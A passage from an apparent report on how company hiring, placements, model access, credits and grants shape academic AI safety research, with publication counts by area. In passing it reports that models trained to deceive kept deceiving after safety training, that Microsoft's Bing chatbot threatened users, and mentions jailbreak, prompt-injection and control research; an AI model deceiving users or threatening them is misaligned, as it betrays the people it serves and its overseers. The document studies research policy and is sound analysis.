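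Acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two to three years. The economists summarise the effect as 2 to 6 points. It was largest for students and postdocs, growing from 4.3 points in the first year to 9.4 in the third. For established academics, it stayed at around 2 points.

Among students and postdocs, the gain in employment at top firms went mainly to men. Having a paper accepted did not lastingly increase women's chances of working at these firms, but it made them about 7 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track one to two years later. An accepted paper therefore seems to have led men and women to different employers, though the results for women come from only 728 people.

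Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gives them a booth and a chance to recruit. Having a paper accepted at ICLR raised a student's or postdoc's chance of joining a sponsor within three years by 10 percentage points, and nearly all of that increase came from people joining the six top firms.

Accepted papers still scored an average of 0.38 points higher than the reweighted rejected papers, so part of the effect may reflect better work. When the economists instead paired each accepted author with one similar rejected author, their estimates were noisier but about the same size. An effect of a few percentage points looks sound to me, but I am less confident in the exact figure for any one year.

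Researchers who moved to top firms also published less. Miserocchi and colleagues compared them with researchers who moved to tenure-track jobs, over the five years before and after each move. By the fifth year, the annual output of those at top firms had fallen by about 57% relative to the other group. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for the rest of computer science. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result. They treat the number with caution, because if researchers rushed out extra papers to get hired, the later fall would look bigger than it was.

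Evidence on the quality of the remaining work conflicts. In the same data, people at top firms became more likely to write highly cited AI papers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which used a different database, found that researchers' work tended to be less novel and have less impact after the move. Either way, a researcher who stops publishing no longer adds to public work on any topic, and security was among the areas with the largest declines. This is relevant to the fifth premise, the loss of work on important problems, even if the academics who stay don't change topics.

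None of this evidence separates safety research from other research. Most of the AI papers predate large language models, and the six top firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The effects could be much larger or smaller for someone who publishes on jailbreaks today.

### Choosing a topic in the hope of a job

The job market can influence a student's choice of research topic long before she has any contact with a company. If a first-year student notices that older students with papers on prompt injection get offers and those with papers on bias do not, she may choose to work on prompt injection.

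The ICLR comparison supports only part of this account. It shows that publishing an AI paper helps a young researcher get into a top firm, so it is reasonable to hope that a paper will help. But the accepted and rejected authors had all submitted to the same AI conference, so the comparison doesn't show which topics within AI improve the chances of being hired.

Miserocchi and colleagues also compare AI with the rest of computer science, which bears more directly on research topics. Each AI paper a student published before graduating went with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at a top firm, about 7% above the average. Papers in other areas went with a slightly lower chance of such a job and a higher chance of an academic one. These are correlations, and the economists point out that people who already want industry jobs may choose AI for that reason. They turned to ICLR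 partly to avoid this problem. To judge how much these jobs steer research, though, one would want to measure how many students chose AI because they wanted them.

In their data, researchers who later joined top firms had been increasing their output of AI papers faster than others before they moved. This is consistent with firms picking people who were already on the rise, but also with those people writing more AI papers because they hoped to be hired.

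Interviews suggest that company priorities can influence academics even without a contract. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025), in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, found that university AI researchers had absorbed the commercial thinking of technology firms and favoured results that would generalise and scale across many uses. These academics also used companies' interest to advance their own goals. The study covers AI research in general.

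Far more people want a placement in safety research than get one. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal guide to the field, repeats an estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants to its fellowship. If even one in twenty of the unsuccessful applicants had chosen a research topic to improve their chances, the prospect of a fellowship would have influenced the work of more people than the fellowship admitted.

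There is good reason to doubt that so many did. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning, which weakens the incentive to specialise in advance, though its early-2026 advertisement listed experience in one of its research areas as one of several marks of a strong candidate. Many applicants also come from physics, mathematics or ordinary software work. If one of them starts studying jailbreaks to get a fellowship, that adds a researcher to the field without taking one away from another safety problem.

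### Topics before and after a placement

No one seems to have tracked safety researchers' topics before and after an internship, or counted the safety papers footnoted as work done during one. Even a simple count would be useful, though it would give only the minimum number of papers produced during internships.

The closest substitute evidence is about professors and other senior researchers. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both university and company affiliations on the same paper, and compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year with more or less company involvement. This comparison removes differences between people who work with companies and people who don't. Papers with company involvement were more likely to be about computer science, engineering or language processing, and less likely to apply AI to medicine, biochemistry or physics.

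Yue illustrates the comparison with Joelle Pineau, then a professor at McGill University and a research leader at Facebook. In 2018, she published with university colleagues on cancer treatment in mice and on the control of a smart wheelchair. She also published with industry colleagues on the reliability of research in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

Yue takes the difference in topics as a sign that companies constrain what researchers do. I think it is good evidence that company teams work on different things, but weaker evidence that a company job changes a person's research as a whole. Someone with two jobs can take each idea to the employer it suits. With only one job, she might have written the same papers or dropped the medical work, and we can't tell which from a comparison within one year. The sample also ends before 2017 and consists mostly of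 established researchers, whose habits may be harder to change than a student's.

A better test would compare people who got a placement with people who narrowly missed one. MATS, for example, has mentors' rankings of its applicants, and it had trained 446 fellows before this summer's 120. With the programme's help, researchers could take applicants just above and just below the line, collect what each had written before applying, and classify the papers they wrote over the next three years. The people classifying the papers should not know who got in. They should also exclude the paper from the placement, because the host probably influenced its topic heavily and the question is whether the change lasts.

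If successful applicants moved towards their hosts' topics and stayed there, while narrowly rejected applicants with the same earlier interests did not, that would be good evidence that placements steer research. Some of the rejected applicants will find similar placements elsewhere, so the difference between the groups would understate the true effect.

Even this test would miss students who chose a topic in the hope of getting in, because they would be in both groups. To find them, researchers would need to record what students plan to study when they start their doctorates, and check whether new students' plans change after companies start or stop hiring in an area. Hiring might still not be the cause of a change, because an exciting discovery can lead companies to hire and students to switch topics at the same time.

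### An intern who brings her own project

Now suppose Ines arrives at the company with an interpretability project she began two years earlier. Her supervisor likes it and gives her a summer to finish it. The paper has a company affiliation and a company co-author, as the prompt-injection paper did, but this is selection rather than steering because she chose the project before she arrived.

Some programmes let researchers pursue their own ideas, though at MATS this depends on the mentor. One mentor, on a stream about monitoring AI systems, warns fellows not to expect it. Another proposes about five projects but will also consider a fellow's own if it is promising and fits the mentor's research interests. Redwood Research assigns projects by default but will hear pitches. According to cleverhack, the MATS Residency pays up to 30 researchers a year between $155,000 and $285,000 to pursue their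 own long-term agendas, with advisers from company labs, among others.

But the company can influence a project even when Ines thinks of it and chooses it herself. If she knows that a mentor accepts only proposals close to his interests, she may write one to suit him, though she would have proposed something else to a different mentor. The company's influence depends on whether she had started the work, or at least settled on it, before she thought of applying.

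Ines's project can also change after she arrives. Her supervisor suggests trying her method on prompt injections, because the company has plenty of examples and she has only ten weeks left. The method works, and the resulting paper is about detecting prompt injections. Ines would truthfully say she spent the summer on her own project, while anyone classifying the paper by its abstract would record a switch from interpretability to a product defence. Both would be partly right, and only her next few papers would show whether she had changed direction or just used prompt injections as a convenient test case.

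## Grants, computing power and access to models

Ines's interpretability project shifted towards prompt injection partly because the company had many examples of it to share with her. Academics who never take a placement also need resources that companies hold, and what they can get limits the questions they can answer. How much they depend on companies varies greatly with the question.

### Levels of access

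The most basic level of access is a chat window, or a paid interface through which a program sends a model text and receives its answers. Researchers call this black-box access, because they see what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between. It is enough to look for jailbreaks, to plant instructions in a web page and see whether an agent follows them, or to check whether a chatbot gives different advice to people with different names. It is a poor way to show that a fault is absent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour. Older models also often become unavailable after newer ones come out, as *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) pointed out, so results can become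 impossible to check.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples and the company trains a copy of the model on them, but keeps the weights. Researchers can use this to test whether a little extra training undoes a model's refusals. They can also bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts miss, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. They still can't trace how the model arrives at an answer, and the company can reject their training examples.

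Researchers can do much more with a model when they can download its weights. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined over 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights, and over 130 that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of use it identified, five are possible only with the weights, two mostly need them and one does not. CSET chose the open-model papers because they needed the weights, so these numbers show the range of possible work, not how common each kind is. The main drawback of open models is that results from them may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

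Companies also trained many of the open models, so academics who use them still rely on companies in a sense. But once academics have downloaded a model, the company that trained it can't take back or change their copy, or monitor what they do with it.

Researchers can investigate where a model's behaviour came from if they have its training data and the intermediate versions saved during training. For example, they can look for the point at which a model began to flatter its users and the training text that led it to do so. Companies rarely share either for their commercial models. Some non-profits release both, as EleutherAI does for its Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, but these are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

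| Access | Safety questions it allows | Questions it rules out | Alternative to a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or paid interface | Can a user jailbreak the model? Does a hidden instruction divert it? | Why did it fail? Does it have triggers that nobody has tried? | Open models, for questions that aren't about one product |
| Fine-tuning service | Does extra training remove refusals or bring out dangerous abilities? | What happens inside the model when it refuses? | Fine-tuning an open model |
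| Downloadable weights | Which internal activity leads to an answer? Can a new method make refusals harder to remove? | Does the result hold for the strongest commercial models? | Non-profit and university models |
| Training data and intermediate versions | When did a behaviour appear, and which data produced it? | The same questions about commercial models | Non-profit models such as OLMo |
| Records of real use | What do people ask for, and how often do conversations go wrong? | What happened to the user afterwards? | Small public collections of conversations |

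Academics therefore depend on companies most for post-deployment research and least for interpretability and new training methods, at least on modest models. Ines hardly needed a company to study the topic she gave up, so lack of access can't explain that choice, although it could explain why she never considered studying lonely chatbot users.

### Records of real use

Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only companies have logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and the results of internal tests. They also wrote that partnerships with academics typically came with tight limits and that the company had to approve publication.

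*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a looser arrangement that Anthropic piloted that spring. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and a program grouped the answers. The researchers saw only the groups and their sizes. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

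The terms gave the researchers real independence, including the freedom to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) limits its right of review to the accuracy of the research, users' privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. Anthropic removed or edited fewer than 4% of the groups of answers in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading results.

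The pilot could not support every kind of post-deployment study. It covered only consumer accounts, so it left out businesses that build hiring tools on Claude. Each study drew a fresh random sample, so researchers couldn't follow a lonely user over several months. They also couldn't read the conversations to check Claude's answers. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But people in WildChat use chatbots more casually, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data.

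Anthropic chose the three groups for their expertise and because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. This is a sensible way to start, but it favours researchers with existing ties, much like the Meta collaboration described earlier, where academics with such ties led the work. Anthropic has invited other researchers to say what they would study, but by August it had not decided how far it could expand the scheme. For now, academics without such a relationship have little more than public collections to work with if they want to study deployed chatbots.

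### Reliance and capture

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* measures how much researchers use what companies make, across language research as a whole. Will Aitken and three colleagues randomly selected 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference, and recorded each paper's most important citations, which were the trained models it used, its datasets and the earlier results it tried to beat. If a model was built on another model, they traced it back to one trained from scratch. Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one model that others had already trained, as did 43 of the 50 papers with no company or non-profit author.

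More than half of each type of important citation to work from 2022 was to work with a company author, but only 13.3% of that year's papers in the field's main archive had one. Aitken and colleagues concluded that researchers cited company work at least three times as often as one would expect.

The true ratio is probably lower, because the 13.3% comes from Abdalla and colleagues' count, which left out smaller and unlisted companies, whereas Aitken's group counted any business. Bosten and Kleinberg found 36% for the same year. If that is the expected level, company work could not reach three times it, which would be 108% of citations. Companies' contributions still appear more often than their share of papers would suggest, but by a smaller factor.

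Aitken and colleagues define reliance as needing something so much that one could not succeed without it, and capture as private industry using its influence to affect the direction of research and its findings. They offer two readings of their results. The first is that industry and academia are collaborating in a way that benefits both. Companies have put a great deal of money into the field, recent progress might not have happened without that money, and earlier studies found that professors with industry funding publish more. The second is that companies have captured the field. If nearly everyone has to start from a company's model, research questions may come to follow the company's interests, and a researcher with no alternative isn't choosing to collaborate in the usual sense.

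Researchers can rely on a company without being captured by it. If a researcher downloads a company's model to study how models store facts, as she had already planned to do, she relies on the company, but the company hasn't changed her question. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that proving capture would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions, or discussed their results differently, without this reliance. They suggest comparing periods or subfields in which companies were more and less present. Nobody seems to have done this for safety research.

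### How much computing power academics have

The figure of four GPUs per academic comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which surveyed 50 people at 35 institutions. The researchers spread the questionnaire by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups for three weeks in April 2024. The typical respondent could use the four GPUs for days at a time. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for purposes such as running models, fine-tuning them and training small ones. Only 17% reported training models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Fifty volunteers can't represent academics everywhere, and their answers are more than two years old.

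Other figures point to a shortage of computing power. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites a survey in which 66% of scientists rated satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. It also reports that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power that complex AI work needs. A student in Africa may depend on a company's free tools for work that Ines could do on her university's machines.

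The shortage affects some projects more than others. A workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), reported in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), concluded that few researchers need hundreds of GPUs for weeks but many need four to eight that they can use interactively. Four GPUs are therefore near the lower end of what an ordinary project requires. They are enough for interpretability work on a small model or for fine-tuning a medium-sized one, but not for training a large model from scratch to test a new safety method.

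More computing power may also help academics compete. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that access to GPUs was associated with greater publishing success and more citations. But *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, at least for the leading language conferences.

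In the United States, the public computing programmes that offer researchers an alternative to company resources are changing. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, whose rules are still under discussion. The NSF award that funds ACCESS, an older scheme that allocates time on national computers, ends in 2027. Big research universities get most of the benefit from these national resources, with about 71% of the users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

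Ordinary public grants have become harder to win. The NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 financial year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Rejections make companies' offers more attractive to researchers. Public funding also influences what academics study. Gabrielle Allen and Michela Taufer warn that academics who need grants for promotion may choose topics that can get funded over those they think most important.

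### Credits and their conditions

Companies' credit schemes for safety research are modest. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for any of its publicly available models. Its areas of interest are alignment, fairness, effects on society, lessons from other disciplines, interpretability, misuse and robustness. OpenAI describes its research questions as illustrative and invites others, but reviewers check whether a proposal fits the programme's research priorities, according to the company's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. A researcher who changes university can't transfer the credits and must apply again.

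The list of suggested questions covers much more than product-relevant defences. One question under misuse asks for red-teaming methods that would help developers release their systems responsibly, which plainly suits OpenAI, but the questions about fairness could produce findings that the company would not welcome. $1,000 is too little to redirect a researcher's career, but it could sway a researcher's choice between two cheap projects if only one is on the list.

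Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for safety and alignment research, but it doesn't include unreleased or experimental models. Neither company's program would have given Ines the model weights, training data or usage records.

Companies offer far more to scientists in other fields than to safety researchers, so an academic seeking credits would do better to use the models in chemistry than to study their safety. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced up to $50,000 in credits per project and 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. OpenAI plans to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT's advanced features as part of a $250 million science initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

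It is also hard to plan several years of research around these schemes. In September 2026, Olga Lavinda examined the public terms of ten access programmes, six of them run by company labs, for *After the Award*. Six of the ten did not specify how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about how researchers used it or what came of it. University approval can be another obstacle. Lavinda followed her own award of a 25-person workspace at an American university whose rules required a review even of free AI tools. She asked for approval and got an automatic ticket number but no answer within 18 days, although a company would count an award like hers as access granted.

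### A safe harbour for outside testers

Anyone with an account can attack a commercial model, but terms of service often forbid the methods safety testers use, and a company that catches someone using them can suspend the account or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about a proposal to protect testers, Shayne Longpre said that researchers fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the company. He argued that this fear discourages them from tackling certain problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports on a review of seven leading developers' policies, which found that none gave outside testers comprehensive protection.

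Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in favour in March 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported the idea.

In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from a federal law against breaking digital locks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office declined partly because the law doesn't cover the researchers' most common methods. Jailbreak prompts, prompt injections and opening a new account after a ban do not by themselves violate the law. Researchers could still face claims under other laws,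 including the main federal law against hacking.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Firms that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026). OpenAI chooses who joins its network of testers and what work to commission from them. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws, but asks them to agree the timing with the company first. OpenAI's credit programme does not exempt researchers from its usage rules, and OpenAI tells those who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal.

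In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* was still calling for both kinds of protection, and pointed out that companies could grant most of it in their own contracts without waiting for a law. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) described independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, which either agree to it or pay for it and set the terms either way.

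These rules could push research in two directions. Fear of a ban probably discourages work on jailbreaks, which a company is more likely to flag than a study of bias. But as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes, legal protections for security researchers and companies' own schemes for reporting flaws generally leave out problems such as discrimination and inaccuracy. A student who reports that a chatbot discriminates may therefore lack the established procedure and partial legal cover that a student reporting a prompt injection might have. That would favour research on defences that companies can use, even when companies don't fund it.

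### Grants from companies and philanthropists

A large grant can pay a student's salary for years, so it influences the choice of research topics more than a few hundred dollars of credits does. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The topics OpenAI listed included interpretability, scalable oversight (helping people supervise models on tasks too hard for them to check) and weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one).

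OpenAI said that applicants needed no experience of alignment and that it wanted people who would be working on it for the first time. It therefore deliberately steered any newcomer who won a grant and would otherwise have worked on something else. But the the work it steered them towards was controlling future systems more capable than people, which had little to do with the chatbot OpenAI was selling at the time. Five months later, OpenAI disbanded the team whose work the grants were meant to extend.

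Some funds pool money from several sources. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners in October 2023, with more than $10 million in initial funding. Its main purpose was to develop new tests and red-teaming methods for dangerous abilities, which the four companies also need for their own models. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI joined in early 2026 with £5.6 million, and the total reached £27 million. The project's research agenda runs from complexity theory and game theory to interpretability. The institute, a government body, wrote the agenda, so contributing companies have less say over topics than they would in their own schemes.

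Philanthropic funders can also influence research topics. In the classification of conference papers, 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total, acknowledge Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That is more than the 107 with a Google DeepMind author. The next most acknowledged philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8 papers. Acknowledgements are a weak basis for comparing philanthropy with company support, because authors may not mention a small gift of credits.

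Philanthropists also specify research topics. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety, including jailbreaks, and expected to spend about $40 million. A student who took up jailbreaks that year might have been responding to this funding, but someone counting publications could easily attribute the choice to the influence of companies. The two kinds of funder aren't fully separate, since Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, was an early investor in Anthropic.

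### When scarcity does the steering

Suppose no company cared what academics studied. Ines, a researcher, shares four GPUs with her group, her supervisor's last grant proposal failed, and she needs a paper within a year. She can't get the records for a study of lonely users, and her department can't train a large model to try out a new safety method. Testing a public chatbot requires only an account, so she chooses that project. If each prompt and its answer cost one cent, $1,000 would pay for 100,000 attempts. The chatbot's maker gets useful information about its product, though all it did to bring this about was sell the chatbot.

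This would produce much the same publication record as deliberate company influence, but it calls for different remedies. If a university banned company grants and credits, Ines would have even fewer resources and might find the cheap project more attractive. More public computing power would help with the large model, and expanding Anthropic's pilot would help with some questions about users.

Scarce resources can be only part of the reason for the number of jailbreak papers, because interpretability research on a small open model is also cheap. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 50 papers without company or non-profit authors analysed existing models or methods, compared with 5 of the 44 with company authors, and they note that such work needs little computing power. Interpretability is also the largest category in the conference classification, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers.

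Scarcity also depends partly on companies, because they decide which kinds of access are cheap. They sell model outputs to anyone with a credit card but don't share conversation logs, for reasons that include privacy and the risk of lawsuits. These decisions affect what academics can study, even if nobody at the company had them in mind.

The near-miss comparison suggested for placements would also work for safety academics who won time on NAIRR and those who narrowly missed it. If a shortage of computing power had been influencing their choice of research, the winners should move away from quick tests of public chatbots while the others continue with them. The applicants' students would be worth following too, because anyone who applies for a large amount of computing already has a project in mind that needs it.

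## What product-relevant means and where company research goes

The fourth premise is that company ties push academics towards product-relevant defences. A defence is product-relevant if a company could build it into a product it sells now or will sell soon, to reduce misuse, embarrassment or liability. The definition doesn't depend on who funded the work, because a test of a public chatbot can help the chatbot's maker even if no company paid for it. It doesn't depend on the researcher's motives either. If Ines invents a filter for prompt injections out of curiosity, on her university's machines, the filter is still product-relevant.

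The definition covers methods, so a discovery about a model doesn't qualify until someone turns it into a method a company can use. "Soon" is vague, but a sensible reading is that the method needs only ordinary engineering to get into a product, not another research breakthrough. People will still disagree about some cases.

### What the term does not mean

A product-relevant defence may do little for safety. For example, a filter that stops a shop's chatbot from swearing at customers saves the shop embarrassment but protects hardly anyone. Some researchers hope to build AI systems with a mathematical proof that their risk stays below a set level. If they succeed, their work might matter more for safety than any filter, but nobody can provide such a proof for today's chatbots.

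Research can be relevant to a product without making the model more capable. To avoid bad publicity, a company may accept a model that refuses more requests, even if that makes it less useful to some honest customers.

Product relevance is easy to confuse with concern for present harms. A study of whether months of conversation with a chatbot leave people lonelier is about a product on sale today, but it gives the company nothing to build into that product, and the company's critics may well quote it in court.

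Refusal training is a clear case of a product-relevant defence. It goes straight into the chatbot and reduces both misuse and embarrassment.

Learning from human ratings also qualifies, and it makes models more capable. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but that it benefits companies most by making models much more helpful. The same line of research includes debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges between them. Debate is meant for future systems whose work people can't easily check, and in 2024 it was too undeveloped to help with any product on sale.

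Interpretability research usually isn't product-relevant. A company can't sell the discovery of which internal activity corresponds to deception, for example. But on her placement, Ines used an interpretability method to detect prompt injections, and a company could build that detector into a product. Someone sorting papers by method would put this project in the same category as her earlier work, although only the placement project is product-relevant.

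Demonstrations of deceptive behaviour don't count as product-relevant. In a 2024 experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to deceive and then applied standard safety training, and the models generally went on deceiving. Developers need to know that safety training can fail this way, but the experiment doesn't give them a better method.

Research on a chatbot's persuasiveness counts as a defence if it trains the chatbot to flatter users less, but not if it only measures how far the chatbot shifts their opinions. The two kinds of research are closely connected, because learning from human ratings, a product-relevant method, can encourage flattery and so cause a harm that someone else has to study. Strauss and colleagues cite work by Anthropic researchers which found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

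| Research | Product-relevant? | Makes the model more capable? | Studies harm from products in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | No, and it can make it less helpful | No |
| Learning from human ratings | Yes, in its established forms | Yes | No |
| Interpretability | Seldom, unless it yields a detector or a fix | Perhaps indirectly | Seldom |
| Demonstrations of deceptive behaviour | No | No | No |
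| Measuring a chatbot's persuasiveness | No, though a method of reducing it would be | No | Yes, if it studies real users |

### What three companies published up to mid-2024

Delaney and colleagues collected papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author gave one of the three companies as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted it best.

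Enhancing human feedback, which includes debate and learning from ratings, accounted for 31 papers (39%). Interpretability had 19 (24%), robustness to unusual or hostile inputs had 10 (13%), and tests for dangerous properties had 9 (11%). The other 11 papers covered five areas, with only one (1%) on model organisms (deliberately faulty models). There were none on multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

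The zero is partly a result of the search. Google DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems, but its papers either lacked the right keywords in their titles or had first authors from elsewhere. In a collection of 80 papers, a few such omissions can change the smaller percentages a lot. The study also left out research on reducing risks from systems already in use, so it can't show how much companies publish on that subject.

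Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stand to gain from each area. They considered three incentives:

- **Reputation.** Safety work can attract customers and staff, and it can prevent a scandal. Microsoft had one in 2023, when its Bing chatbot threatened users.
- **Regulation.** A company may need a method to comply with a law, or want to be ready for one.
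- **Usefulness.** Some safety work also makes the product better.

Learning from human ratings is relevant to products because it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and more helpful. Robustness would let companies sell AI for riskier jobs such as surgery, but they may not publish all their robustness work, since attackers could learn from it. Companies also have a reason to develop tests for dangerous properties themselves, because they can then influence what regulators ask for, and they may prefer tests that are easy to pass.

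Companies have the least incentive to study model organisms. A company that publishes a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If its products later cause harm, a court may also be more likely to find it negligent because it knew about the danger. The incentive to study multi-agent safety is also weak, because when several companies' systems cause an accident together, each company can blame the others.

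Interpretability doesn't fit this scheme well. Few customers notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet it was the second-largest area. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it attracts technical staff, but also that it may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, whose researchers wrote most of the interpretability papers. They left companies' values out of their analysis because it is hard to say how a general concern about AI risk affects the choice between research areas, but the amount of interpretability work is a sign that values can matter a good deal.

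### How the forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (replacing today's methods of building AI with inherently safer ones). They expected somewhat more work on honesty, models' tendency to seek power, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its developer). They saw little reason to expect the four largest areas to shrink.

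No one seems to have repeated their count for 2025 and 2026. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, but its totals for each research area cover the whole field. The 2026 conference classification, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, also combines companies with everyone else. Together they show whether an area grew, but not whether companies caused the growth.

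| Area | Forecast for companies | Papers from the three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Outputs across the field, 2025 | Conference safety papers, 2019–2026 (of 2,328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | More | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| Unlearning | More | 2 | 18 | No separate category |
| Model organisms | Still few | 1 | 17 on one closely related topic | 5 |
| Multi-agent safety | Still few | 0 | 12 on theory, 12 on tools | 45 |
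| Safety by design | Still few | 2 | 5 on guaranteed safety, 10 on the theory of agents | 27 on the theory of agents |

The forecast looks right about safety by design, which remains a small area. Control has grown, but mostly outside the big conferences, so conference papers alone would make it seem that hardly anybody works on it.

Model organisms are the most doubtful part of the forecast. In 2025, researchers produced 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. These experiments serve much the same purpose as model organisms, although Arb Research lists them separately. Anthropic also includes model organisms among the subjects it pays outside fellows to study. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach and might continue with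 it despite the usual incentives. Anthropic's funding is still a counterexample to the fourth premise, because the company is encouraging outsiders to do research that it can't put into a product and that may cause it legal trouble.

Interpretability also seems to have remained a priority, at least at Anthropic. In July 2026, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, urged Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection.

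Publications are a poor guide to how companies divide their effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had a language model judge from titles whether 86 posts from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 papers from Google DeepMind were about safety. Safety's share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. But a commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched. Another objected that companies seldom publish the research that improves their best models. If so, safety's share of publications could change even if researchers kept doing the same work.

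### A wider count of companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues included research on AI products already in use, which Delaney and colleagues had left out. They compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

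To find the safety papers, they first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust", which removed about half the collection. A language model then checked the rest and rejected most of them, leaving 1,178. It put each paper in one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release, including addictiveness and persuasiveness
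- ethics and bias
- AI agents and their interactions
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Safety made up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities', adjusted for each institution's share of the authors. So companies weren't neglecting safety overall, at least in what they published. Their safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and both areas grew quickly. They wrote little about policy, risks after release or AI agents, and largely left research on bias to universities.

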